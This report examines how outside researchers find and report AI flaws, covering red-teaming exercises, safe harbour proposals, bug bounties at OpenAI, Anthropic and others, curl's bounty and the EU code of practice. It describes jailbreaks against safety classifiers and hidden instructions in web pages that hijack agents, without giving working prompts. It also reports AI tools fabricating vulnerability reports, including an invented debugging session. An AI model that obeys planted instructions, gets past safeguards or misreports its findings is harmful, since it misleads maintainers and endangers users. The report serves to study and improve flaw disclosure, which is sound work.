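| Audience | DEF CON, 2023 | NIST online round, 2024 | Arlington, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Scores, then the public report and data | A public report about a year later | Talks with officials and developers; they wrote the report themselves |
| Companies | The same public report and data | NIST promised them the evaluation data | Staff attended the event |
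| Public | Report and dataset in 2024 | Report in November 2025 | Press coverage in August 2025 |

The DEF CON report and dataset were available online to companies and the public, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Withholding the Arlington report probably harmed the companies little, because they had people at the exercise, but it harmed the public much more. A hospital or school using one of the four products had no official way to learn what the testers had found, and other researchers could not learn which of NIST's categories had proved too vague.

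The Arlington testers knew what they had found, since they had written it up, but they had no public sign that it mattered. An academic can cite a published report and a job applicant can show it to an employer, and the blogger was openly pleased when WIRED covered the work. Participants who had come mainly to learn or to meet people lost less when the report went unpublished.

None of the three exercises seems to have given participants the most useful kind of feedback, an account of what each company changed. Someone who tested a chatbot at DEF CON could read the published report and download the conversations without finding out whether the developer had fixed anything.

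Singh and colleagues found that companies, too, rarely told the consultant red teamers they hired what they had done about the problems reported. One consultant recalled developers saying that they might use his team's prompts to update their safety filters. Changes to the content policy also seemed to be "on the table", but he never found out whether either had happened. Reporting back is difficult partly for technical reasons, because developers can't simply patch a model as they would ordinary software, and one fix may address many reports or only half of one. But a company could still tell a tester that it had changed a filter.

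### Who took part again

The Arlington exercise is a poor test of whether leaving a report unpublished discourages experts from returning. Everyone on its red team had taken part in the earlier online round, but the organisers had picked them for their scores. They also returned within weeks, before there was a report to publish. A better test would invite the same people to a third exercise and compare their response with that of testers whose report was published. There is no sign that anyone has done this.

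NIST missed an easy chance to ask red teamers in the pilot whether they would do more red teaming. Its questionnaire covered how many attacks they had tried, how much effort these took and whether they would use the application again for personal, professional or academic purposes.

The evidence from DEF CON is also limited. Cody Ho, a computer science student at Stanford, entered the 2023 contest five times and achieved two of the four winning scores. His repeat entries show how absorbing the contest was, but he made them all in one weekend, long before the organisers published anything. Participants in the 2024 contest got a more direct response, because judges assessed every flaw report by hand over the weekend. CSET does not report how many of the 2024 entrants had also competed in 2023. Even if few had returned, the result would be hard to interpret, because the second contest was more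 demanding and had less publicity.

The blogger is the only Arlington tester who has publicly reacted to the missing report on their own site, and the posts don't say they would refuse the next invitation. NIST has since given testers some reason to accept one by publishing findings from a later competition, run by its AI centre, CAISI, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Surveys and field studies offer more direct evidence on whether hearing back makes people return.

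## Reporting flaws to AI companies: channels, legal risk and bounties

Anyone with an account can find a flaw in a chatbot that is already on sale, without being invited to test it and often without knowing anyone at the company that built it. OpenAI's red teamers and the testers in Arlington knew who would receive their findings. Uninvited researchers have to work out who should receive theirs, and some never file a report.

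### Finding somewhere to report

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know what channels existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic, or could not tell which one applied to their flaw. Even fewer knew about bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software companies coordinate over security flaws. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead, where attackers can see them as soon as the developer can.

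Someone who finds the right address may still not know whether the company wants the report. Google sorts attacks through prompts into four categories and accepts only three of them in its bounty. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that most AI vendors, 115 in all, had not updated their disclosure policies to cover AI flaws. These included Intel, Samsung and Zoom. The coding tool Cursor was also among them, although its developers had fixed AI flaws, such as one that let an attacker run code through planted text.

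A researcher who gives up at this point never becomes a contributor, so a company's retention rate, even if published, would not reflect the loss.

### Account bans and legal threats

Companies write terms of use to stop people misusing their models. But a researcher checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon types much the same prompts as someone who wants to make one, so the company may close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

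In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers to protect good-faith researchers in two ways. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they followed the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep attackers from abusing the technical safe harbour, a company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers get protected accounts. Alternatively, it could offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

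The technical safe harbour probably matters more day to day. Suspending a researcher's account is much easier than suing them, and it can halt all their other projects on the same model. Companies had already suspended good-faith researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

Fear of reprisals may lower the quality of research well before anyone stops. According to Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, researchers may pick milder attacks, or test text when images would be more revealing. Some share their findings only with close contacts. These observations came from informal discussions among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from the protections. They are good evidence that experienced researchers worry about reprisals, but don't show how many have held back or quit.

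Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that none of the seven developers the team assessed offered comprehensive protection at the time. No major developer appears to have adopted the proposal in full since.

In January 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the nearest thing to a common standard (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that join can display a banner on their HackerOne profile and promise, among other things, not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* named no AI developer that had joined, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

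Meta offers a safe harbour to researchers in its bounty programme if they act in good faith and comply fully with its rules, so a researcher who breaks one rule could lose the protection. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks to coordinate the timing. It also expects them to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That limit is harder to follow for a jailbreak than for a leaking database, because showing that a jailbreak works reliably can take dozens of harmful prompts.

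Company promises also have limits, because a company cannot waive criminal law. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this did not necessarily cover all AI research. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, even keeping the evidence can be a crime. Few of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* comparison had any guidance for this situation.

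### Waiting for a reply

Researchers who report a flaw often don't know when to expect an answer. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found that the chance of getting one varied dramatically between companies. They described a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programmes, and that those without connections might hear nothing. They thought this was partly because companies had too few people working through a long queue.

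The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, compared the bounties of nine developers as of June 2026. It found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. It described the other five as follows:

| Company | What the bounty covers | Top reward | When finders may publish | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks on biological topics; security flaws | $35,000 | NDA applies | Not specified |
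| OpenAI | Jailbreaks on biological topics | $25,000 | NDA applies | Not specified |
| Google | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | $20,000 | When they choose, after advance notice | A promise to respond "promptly" and send updates |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | $30,000 | After giving Meta reasonable time | None listed |
| xAI | Security flaws only | $20,000 | After the report is closed | About a day for triage and three weeks for a fix |

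The comparison leaves out OpenAI's public safety bounty and its security bounty, and OpenAI has since doubled the biological reward. Only xAI has actual figures for response times, which date from 2025. They do not help anyone reporting harmful model behaviour, which xAI excludes from its bounty. Google comes closest of the five to guaranteeing feedback, as it promises regular updates, but it sets no deadline.

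### One form for several companies

A single flaw can affect models from several companies. There is little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors, so a researcher who wants all of them to fix it has to tell each one. If planted text can take over agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the researcher has to fill in at least 17 required fields across the three bounty forms (five, eight and four), and each company asks for different details. Researchers asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues several times where to report flaws like this, and the answer was often several places.

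FLARE-AI is their open-source attempt to replace these forms with one. It works in three steps:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the report and brings up guidance on contacting the proper authorities.
2. The other answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher with more to tell can fill in up to 30.
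3. The researcher downloads the report or sends it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models affected, and by default it keeps no copy.

The number of fields was a compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and companies, which wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. A report that names only "Claude", for example, could refer to any of several models, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product.

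FLARE-AI could also improve feedback because it is designed to let companies send status updates to the person who filed the report. This only helps if companies use it and the researcher has left contact details. Researchers who fear a ban may prefer to stay anonymous, but then they would not hear back. Only three of the 12 existing systems accept anonymous reports.

In trials, security researchers used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had already found. Some of the terms confused them. They also wanted an "unknown" option for questions they could not answer, and space to explain the files they uploaded. The developers made these changes. However, the participants had already agreed to spend time on the form, so they were probably more patient than someone who has just stumbled on a flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues leave to future research whether FLARE-AI increases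 the number of reports or speeds up triage.

An easier form could also slow down replies. Red teamers warned FLARE-AI's designers that near-identical reports might flood the system. Companies already receive so many AI-written reports that GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). If one click sends a weak report to ten companies, ten triage teams have to read it. The designers would need to catch duplicates before sending them, and the red teamers suggested software that recognises similar reports even when the wording differs.

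FLARE-AI also does little to help researchers get paid. A researcher who wants a bounty may still have to go through the company's own programme and meet its rules on what qualifies.

### OpenAI's bounties from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within a day. But the programme covered only security, and OpenAI asked people to report harmful model behaviour through a separate form. Its reason, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, was that safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

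OpenAI had a reasonable case for excluding model flaws from its bounty. They are harder to fix fully than a hole in a server, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer a reworded version of it. But the exclusion gave skilled researchers a financial reason to study OpenAI's servers instead of its models.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported that OpenAI raised its top security reward to $100,000 in March 2025. Researchers could also apply for cybersecurity grants, but OpenAI had funded only 28 projects from more than a thousand applications in two years, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

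The public safety bounty followed a year later. Besides hijacked agents, OpenAI accepts reports of its agents doing forbidden things on OpenAI's website at scale, of models leaking proprietary information about their reasoning, and of ways to evade account bans. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI has therefore partly kept its 2023 objection, but it now pays for safety problems that an engineer could fix much as they would fix a bug.

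The scope protects OpenAI's business as well as its users. A researcher can earn money for showing that a model leaks company secrets, but usually not for a jailbreak. OpenAI's example is a jailbreak that makes a model use rude language, but the exclusion also covers far more serious ones.

OpenAI's safety and security teams can move a report between the two bounties, so a researcher who picks the wrong one does not have to start again.

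Safety bounties still paid far less than security bounties. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, put the top safety reward at $7,500, about a thirteenth of the top security reward at the time. A researcher who could do either kind of work would need a strong interest in AI safety to choose the safety bounty.

### What the November 2026 changes reward

OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. The $100,000 limit is the same as in 2025, so the increase mainly benefits people who find ordinary serious flaws, who probably far outnumber those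 who will ever win the top prize.

OpenAI also added bonuses. A researcher who reports an exceptional critical flaw can earn the full base reward of $100,000 plus up to $72,000 in bonuses, for a total of $172,000. About 42% of that maximum depends on things other than how serious the flaw is, such as how good the report is and how long the researcher has been contributing, so a newcomer would get less than a veteran for the same flaw. If bonuses added the same proportion to a $30,000 base, the researcher would get $51,600.

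Higher base rewards give people more reason to look for flaws at OpenAI than at another company, but someone can collect a reward and never come back.

OpenAI's multiplier for good reports rewards researchers for writing a reliable proof of concept, which shows an engineer when an attack works and how much damage it does. A good proof of concept saves time on triage, and the multiplier makes it less attractive to submit dozens of thin reports. Google already similarly multiplies its AI rewards by between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on the quality of the report. OpenAI's multiplier might also improve feedback, because staff have to judge a report's quality before rewarding it, although they don't have to explain their judgement.

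Short campaigns offer separate bonuses to researchers who test newly launched features. Bounty hunters tend to move on to new programmes, where the easy flaws have not yet been found. The campaigns could help OpenAI keep them, because a new feature has some of the same appeal.

OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports that were still waiting for a decision, and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days. A researcher paid $5,000 two weeks earlier for a flaw now worth $20,000 would receive another $15,000. Backdating the increase may make other researchers less tempted to delay reporting a flaw in the hope of a higher reward, and it spares OpenAI some resentment from people who reported just before the change.

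The loyalty programme is the only part that directly pays people to come back. It has five tiers, with bigger bonuses at higher tiers, so a researcher close to the next tier has a reason to look for another flaw at OpenAI instead of trying another company. How well this works will depend on how people move up. If OpenAI counts all valid reports, it may get many small findings. If it counts only severe ones, most people would be unable to reach the higher tiers. Tiers that expire would keep people active but could drive away anyone who takes a year off to have a child or finish a thesis.

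No published result yet shows whether loyalty bonuses work. OpenAI introduced its bonuses only a month ago, alongside the much higher base rewards, so even a clear rise in returning researchers could be due to either. A fairer test would compare researchers who had just reached a bonus tier with those who had narrowly missed it. OpenAI could do this with its own records, but bounty organisers usually publish only totals. For example, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers.

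Another objection is that loyalty bonuses go partly to people who would have come back anyway. Someone who left because nobody answered their emails, or because they feared a ban, has no loyalty tier to keep. The new bonuses are for security bugs, so they don't directly help researchers who study harmful model behaviour.

Flaws may also be getting harder for independent hunters to find. OpenAI's engineers now use its models to find vulnerabilities, and OpenAI has brought in researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, to do the same. If these teams find the easier flaws first, each discovery will take independent hunters longer, and some of the rise in rewards will only compensate them for the extra time.

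### Anthropic's private bounty

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past its safeguards across a range of dangerous questions. Participants target its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for harmful biological content. The bounty runs privately on HackerOne. Participants sign an NDA but may disclose that the programme exists and that they took part, so they can list it on a CV.

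OpenAI's similar biological bounty divided the money differently in spring 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of its test questions, and smaller rewards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion. This encourages speed, but a researcher who succeeds a day after the winner may get little or no money for equally good work, and has less reason to enter again. Under Anthropic's terms, researchers can still earn a reward after someone else has succeeded, provided their method is new.

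Both companies give researchers permission to do something that might otherwise get them banned, and both pay far more than OpenAI's public safety bounty. They also decide who can take part and keep the findings confidential. These precautions are reasonable when a successful report contains instructions for getting help with a biological weapon, but they prevent outsiders from learning how many people found a jailbreak, how long they waited for a reply or whether they came back for the next round.

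### The Gray Swan contest

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, tests models for AI developers and runs a public red-teaming contest called Arena. It relaunched Arena on October 20, 2026 with $300,000 in prizes sponsored by the AI developers Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contestants hid instructions in material an AI agent would come across, such as a web page or forum post, and tried to make the agent obey them. Gray Swan planned to add new scenarios every week until November 2.

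A contest like this spares researchers several problems they face when reporting alone. They have permission to attack, work in a simulated environment where they can't hurt real users, and deal with one organiser. But they can only attack what that organiser offers. Someone who discovers a flaw while using an AI agent at work still has to find the right company to report it to and the right form to use.

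Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to red team the most advanced models. When Arena opened in September 2024, contestants mostly had to trick chatbots with words, and the best was a lawyer from Melbourne. Clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the better-protected models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much harder to fool, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill.

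Experts may also stop contributing because the work changes and no longer suits their skills, a problem that pay, feedback and legal protection do not address. A lawyer who is good at persuasion might be well paid and get a prompt answer to every report, but still find that the new contests don't suit that skill.

Gray Swan's figures do not show how many people have stopped contributing. Fredrikson said that Arena's community had grown to about 15,000 people and had not shrunk, but Gray Swan measures it by participation in a Discord channel, and people can keep chatting there long after their last contest. He thought the community "definitely would be shrinking" if the company had not worked hard to keep people engaged. He has a commercial interest in describing the community as healthy, which makes his admission that the pool of capable testers is shrinking more credible.

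Prize money can't be the reason most of these people stay, since $300,000 divided equally among 15,000 members would be $20 each. Gray Swan now also offers beginner challenges that stay open between contests, and training certificates that people can use to show their skills. Fredrikson believes that an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. If he is right, newly trained people might replace some of those who drop out, and training might perhaps help others keep up.

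The best performers can get invitations to work on real testing projects. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted participants sign NDAs and sometimes attack models without safeguards. Contestants who move to this work may disappear from the public leaderboard even though they are still red-teaming.

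## The curl bug bounty and the flood of AI-written reports

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it, and its developers put the number of installations at about thirty billion. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and works on it full time. In January 2026 he announced the end of its bug bounty while contributors were still sending reports, because bad reports, many of them written by AI, were wearing out a security team of seven.

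The curl bounty paid for reports of ordinary software flaws, not harmful model behaviour. But reports to AI companies' bounties need the same triage, and Stenberg has published much more about the reports he received than those companies have about theirs.

### How the bounty worked and why it closed

curl launched the bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne programme that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 for each.

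Contributors also got a first reply from the team within an hour on average, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Several members then checked the claim, which took between a few hours and a few days. They closed most reports quickly and moved ordinary bugs to a public list. If a vulnerability was real, they agreed on its severity with the reporter and worked out a patch. Nathan Labenz got very little of this kind of response when he tested GPT-4.

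The problem began in the second half of 2024 and became much worse in 2025. By July 2025 about a fifth of submissions were what Stenberg called AI slop, incorrect reports written by a language model. He later analysed one in a set of slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The function it described as faulty did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the AI had made up the debugging session offered as proof. Other reports were less obviously AI-written but just as poor, and he suspected that AI had misled the people who wrote them too.

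The team had confirmed more than 15% of submissions as vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5% in 2025. Stenberg stopped the payments to remove the incentive for made-up reports. He had also lost patience with reporters who argued at length that their finding was critical but wouldn't help fix it. Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for his successful use of AI, thought ending the payments was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

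Slop may not explain the whole fall in the confirmed share. Stenberg wondered whether researchers had found the easy flaws in the first five years, which would have lowered the share even without AI. Bounties don't fully explain the slop either, since HackerOne found that report numbers at other open-source projects that paid them, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply.

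### The triage arithmetic

If 15% of reports describe real flaws, a team has to read about seven to find one. At 5% it has to read twenty, and curl's rate was below 5%.

Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. If three people spend an hour each on every report, finding a real flaw takes about 20 hours of triage at the old rate and 60 at the new one. Some of his colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so a single invented report could use up all the time they had for the project that week. Eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote this.

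False reports can also delay replies to honest contributors. If a team can assess six reports a week and eight arrive, the backlog grows by two a week. After twelve weeks, 24 reports are waiting, and anyone who reports a real flaw will wait four weeks for an assessment. The team can't serve honest reporters first, because it doesn't know which reports are honest until it has read them.

This doesn't seem to have happened at curl while the bounty was running. Stenberg's figure of one hour for a first reply dates from September 2025, when fewer than one report in twenty was real. The team lost time and morale, but an honest reporter might have noticed nothing until the payments stopped.

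### Bugcrowd and other programmes

Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI, had a similar surge in March 2026. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reported that submissions more than quadrupled within three weeks, and that most of them were false or poor.

Bugcrowd's own figure, given in *sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, is a 334% increase in the queue of reports awaiting triage over that time. A queue can grow much faster than submissions. If a team has 100 reports waiting, clears 100 a week and starts to receive 200 a week, the queue will reach 400 after three weeks, although submissions have only doubled. The number of reports sent to Bugcrowd may therefore have risen by much less than the press coverage suggested. The length of the queue still matters more to contributors, because they have to wait in it.

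Bugcrowd blamed AI for making convincing reports easy to write but no easier to check. It tightened its enforcement and reminded researchers that they were responsible for the accuracy of their reports.

The flood of AI-written reports led some companies to suspend their programmes, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, paused in 2026, as did the bounty programme at Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software. GitHub split its bounty programme into public and private schemes in July.

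### After the money stopped

curl stopped paying on February 1, 2026 and at the same time moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It has changed the rules several times since, and Stenberg's posts and emails give a rough picture of what came in.

| Period | Where people could report | Paid? | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | HackerOne | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
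| 2025 | HackerOne | Yes | Two to four a week | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | GitHub, privately | No | 8 in the month | 1 |
| March and April 2026 | HackerOne | No | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| July 2026 | Nowhere | No | Closed | None |
| One week in November 2026 | GitHub for minor flaws, HackerOne for serious ones | No | 8 | 0 |

The drop in reports in February looked like a success. But GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. In his weekly email of February 27, 2026, Stenberg wrote that new reports came in immediately, as if people had been waiting for the inbox to reopen. Since curl paid no rewards in either month, the change of platform probably caused much of February's drop.

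Ending the payments therefore did not reduce the number of reports for long, but their quality did improve. By April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts, said that slop was no longer a problem. People hoping for easy money may have left, but AI tools had also become much better at finding real flaws. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all stopped paying at once, so better tools probably explain most of the improvement.

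Bugcrowd's experience suggests that money still mattered. In March, Bugcrowd's queues were filling with bad reports, while curl, which wasn't paying for reports, was beginning to receive many good ones. The comparison is limited because Bugcrowd and curl cover different software and attract different people.

We don't know whether curl's best contributors stayed. Stenberg predicted in January that they would, but he has published no count of returning reporters. He noted in a guide for reporters on his blog that most reports come from people who have never sent curl one before. Such a programme depends less on retention than a red team does, but losing a few experienced hunters could still hurt it, even though their departure would barely change the totals.

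### Real flaws, faster than anyone can fix them

The number of reports had doubled and the share confirmed had tripled, so the same small team had at least six times as many real vulnerabilities to handle. The maintainers were more exhausted than ever, even though the number of reports they had to read for each real flaw had returned to about seven, its level before the slop.

The arithmetic covers only the work of finding the real reports. A false report needs no more work once the team closes it, but for a real one somebody has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, draft a public advisory and often adapt the patch to older versions. Stenberg pointed out in his slides that good reports also take longer to assess, because they are detailed enough to need proper checking.

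In May 2026, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's weekly email of May 18. That month he wrote that he was spending almost all his days on reports and that his wife had, for the first time, expressed concern about his hours. He also asked people to forgive the team for sometimes being slow to respond. The team therefore appears to have kept up its replies while it was receiving low-quality AI-written reports, then slowed when the reports were good.

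The curl team closed its inbox for vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. Only paying support customers could get help with a vulnerability. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. No emergency came up, and he couldn't recall any complaints. The break gave the maintainers some rest, but it didn't end the flood. In October curl published 24 vulnerabilities with one release, and then about ten new reports a day came in over a weekend and the days that followed.

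Many of these reports describe real bugs that hardly matter. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports turned out to be ordinary bugs. In November Anthropic sent curl 45 findings from OSS-Scanner, a service curl had asked to join that uses AI to check important open-source software. Anthropic labelled all 45 as vulnerabilities, but Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Another 25 arrived in early December, and the team put them off until after its next release.

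curl can't simply refuse such reports, though. In September someone at Anthropic had used the same scanner to find a memory error that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated "high", and the team released the fix two weeks early. People often advise Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that curl had received hundreds of reports in the past few months and every one had involved AI to some extent. Ignoring them would mean ignoring real holes in software that billions of devices use.

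Checking AI-generated findings can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour reading each one, the review would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, before any fixes. Contrast sells security tools and has reason to pick a striking case, but checking would still cost much more than scanning even if the true ratio were far lower.

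Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub, where anyone can comment, dispute the team's verdict or propose a fix. High-severity and critical flaws still go privately to HackerOne. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that attackers will learn of minor flaws slightly sooner, but the maintainers felt nearly overwhelmed and hoped others would share the work. The team has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so its confirmed rate this autumn isn't comparable with the rate in spring. None of the eight reports in the November week qualified, but one or two might have under the old standard.

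curl has kept up its feedback through all this. Its disclosure policy commits the team to acknowledging each report and to explaining any rejection. Under the October rules a reporter can also follow the discussion of a minor flaw from start to finish, as Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, describes. That is more than OpenAI promises the members of its Red Teaming Network, who are paid.

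### Whom each remedy keeps out

Without rewards, people have little reason to submit a chatbot's guess. But some professionals live on bounties, and Stenberg acknowledged in 2025 that curl might lose highly skilled researchers too. A student with a first finding may mind less, because curl still gives credit by name. Ending payment does little to deter people who sincerely believe an AI has found something, and Stenberg thought there were many of them. OpenAI has instead raised its rewards, but it can afford to hire people to read the reports.

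curl also warned that it would ban and publicly ridicule anyone who submitted slop. Experienced hunters have little to fear from this. A beginner who isn't sure whether a finding is real might well keep quiet, and some of those findings will be real.

People have repeatedly suggested that curl charge a fee for each report, perhaps refundable if the report is good. Stenberg turned this down because international payments are a burden to manage and a fee would deter some people with real findings. A fee would be hardest on people who are poor or live where paying abroad is difficult, and an expert reporting a flaw as a favour may not see why they should pay.

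Screening by reputation is free, but HackerOne's scores didn't help curl much. New users had no reputation to lose, and anyone with a bad score could open another account. A minimum account age would prevent this, but it would also shut out a skilled newcomer who had just signed up to report a serious flaw. Since most of curl's reporters are strangers to the project, a strict reputation threshold would exclude most of them.

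It seems fairer to ask for evidence. Stenberg wants a short first paragraph in the reporter's own words and a reproducer, a script that makes the flaw appear when the team runs it. A newcomer can provide both as well as a veteran can, although the paragraph may be harder for someone who isn't comfortable in English. Asking for this evidence stops reports about functions that don't exist, but it won't stop the flood of valid reports, because reproducers used to be hard to write and now take a prompt or two.

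Limits on quantity exclude nobody, though they slow down the most productive people. curl already limits each contributor to two open code proposals at a time, whether or not they used AI, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026.

**An invitation-only programme** can choose people whose past reports were good and focus on their work. This keeps out nearly all slop, but also every skilled person the organiser hasn't heard of. Curl would have had to give up the source of most of its reports. The approach suits an organiser that already knows who the experts are, but the list will become outdated unless newcomers can join it. Running a public scheme alongside the private one, as GitHub now does, could give newcomers a way in if good public reports lead to invitations.

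AI software could screen the reports first and pass on only the plausible ones. Suppose 100 reports arrive, five of them real, and the filter removes 90% of the false ones but also 10% of the real ones. On average, the team would read 14 reports and find 4.5 real flaws, or about three reports for each flaw instead of twenty. If the filter were trained on past reports, the real ones it removed would probably come disproportionately from people who write unusually or find unusual things, and newcomers are more likely to do both.

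A filter that rejected AI-written text would be useless to curl now because it would reject every report. Filtering by importance is also difficult. Of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, 41 identified a real problem, but the scanner rated most findings as more important than they were. A filter that rated importance the same way would have let nearly all of them through. Filters may do more good by spotting duplicates, which are common now that many people run the same tools on the same code.

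These remedies all reduce the number of incoming reports. The alternative is to find more people to handle them. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but no new customer signed up for a support contract during the July closure, when having one was the only way to get help with a vulnerability.

By late November 2026, curl had merged code from over 200 people that year, more than in any earlier year, and many were new. In his weekly email of November 21, Stenberg wrote that making minor vulnerabilities public had given newcomers more places to start, and that many of them clearly had help from AI. He now spends more of his week reviewing their work, but newcomers who fix bugs take on some of the team's work instead of only adding to it with reports.

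## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The code of practice is voluntary and describes how companies can meet those duties. It covers documentation and copyright for providers in general. For the few with the most advanced models, it also covers "systemic risks", roughly meaning dangers serious enough to affect the whole EU.

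Anyone who wanted to influence the code of practice had to keep commenting on drafts for half a year. By contrast, a single report is enough to help the open-source software project curl, and most people who report a flaw to it are doing so for the first time. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process in April 2025 and gave its reasons, while other groups with similar complaints stayed.

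### Three drafts in four months

The European Commission (2024) invited AI companies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to help draw up the code, under the direction of its AI Office. A public consultation that opened at the same time received almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off on September 30, 2024. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They wrote the text and led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance.

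The chairs published drafts on November 14, December 19 and March 11. Participants had 14 days to comment on the first, 27 days on the second (over Christmas and New Year) and 19 days on the third. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) scheduled a working group meeting for every day of one week in January. Written comments were due on the Wednesday, before the governance meeting on Thursday and the copyright meeting on Friday, so participants had to comment on those parts of the draft before they could hear the chairs explain them.

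The rush came partly from a legal deadline. The European Parliament's research service notes that the AI Act required the code to be ready by May 2, 2025 (EPRS, 2025). In March, the chairs wrote that they needed more time for consultation. The AI Office missed the deadline, and the Commission received the final text on July 10, about three weeks before the rules took effect.

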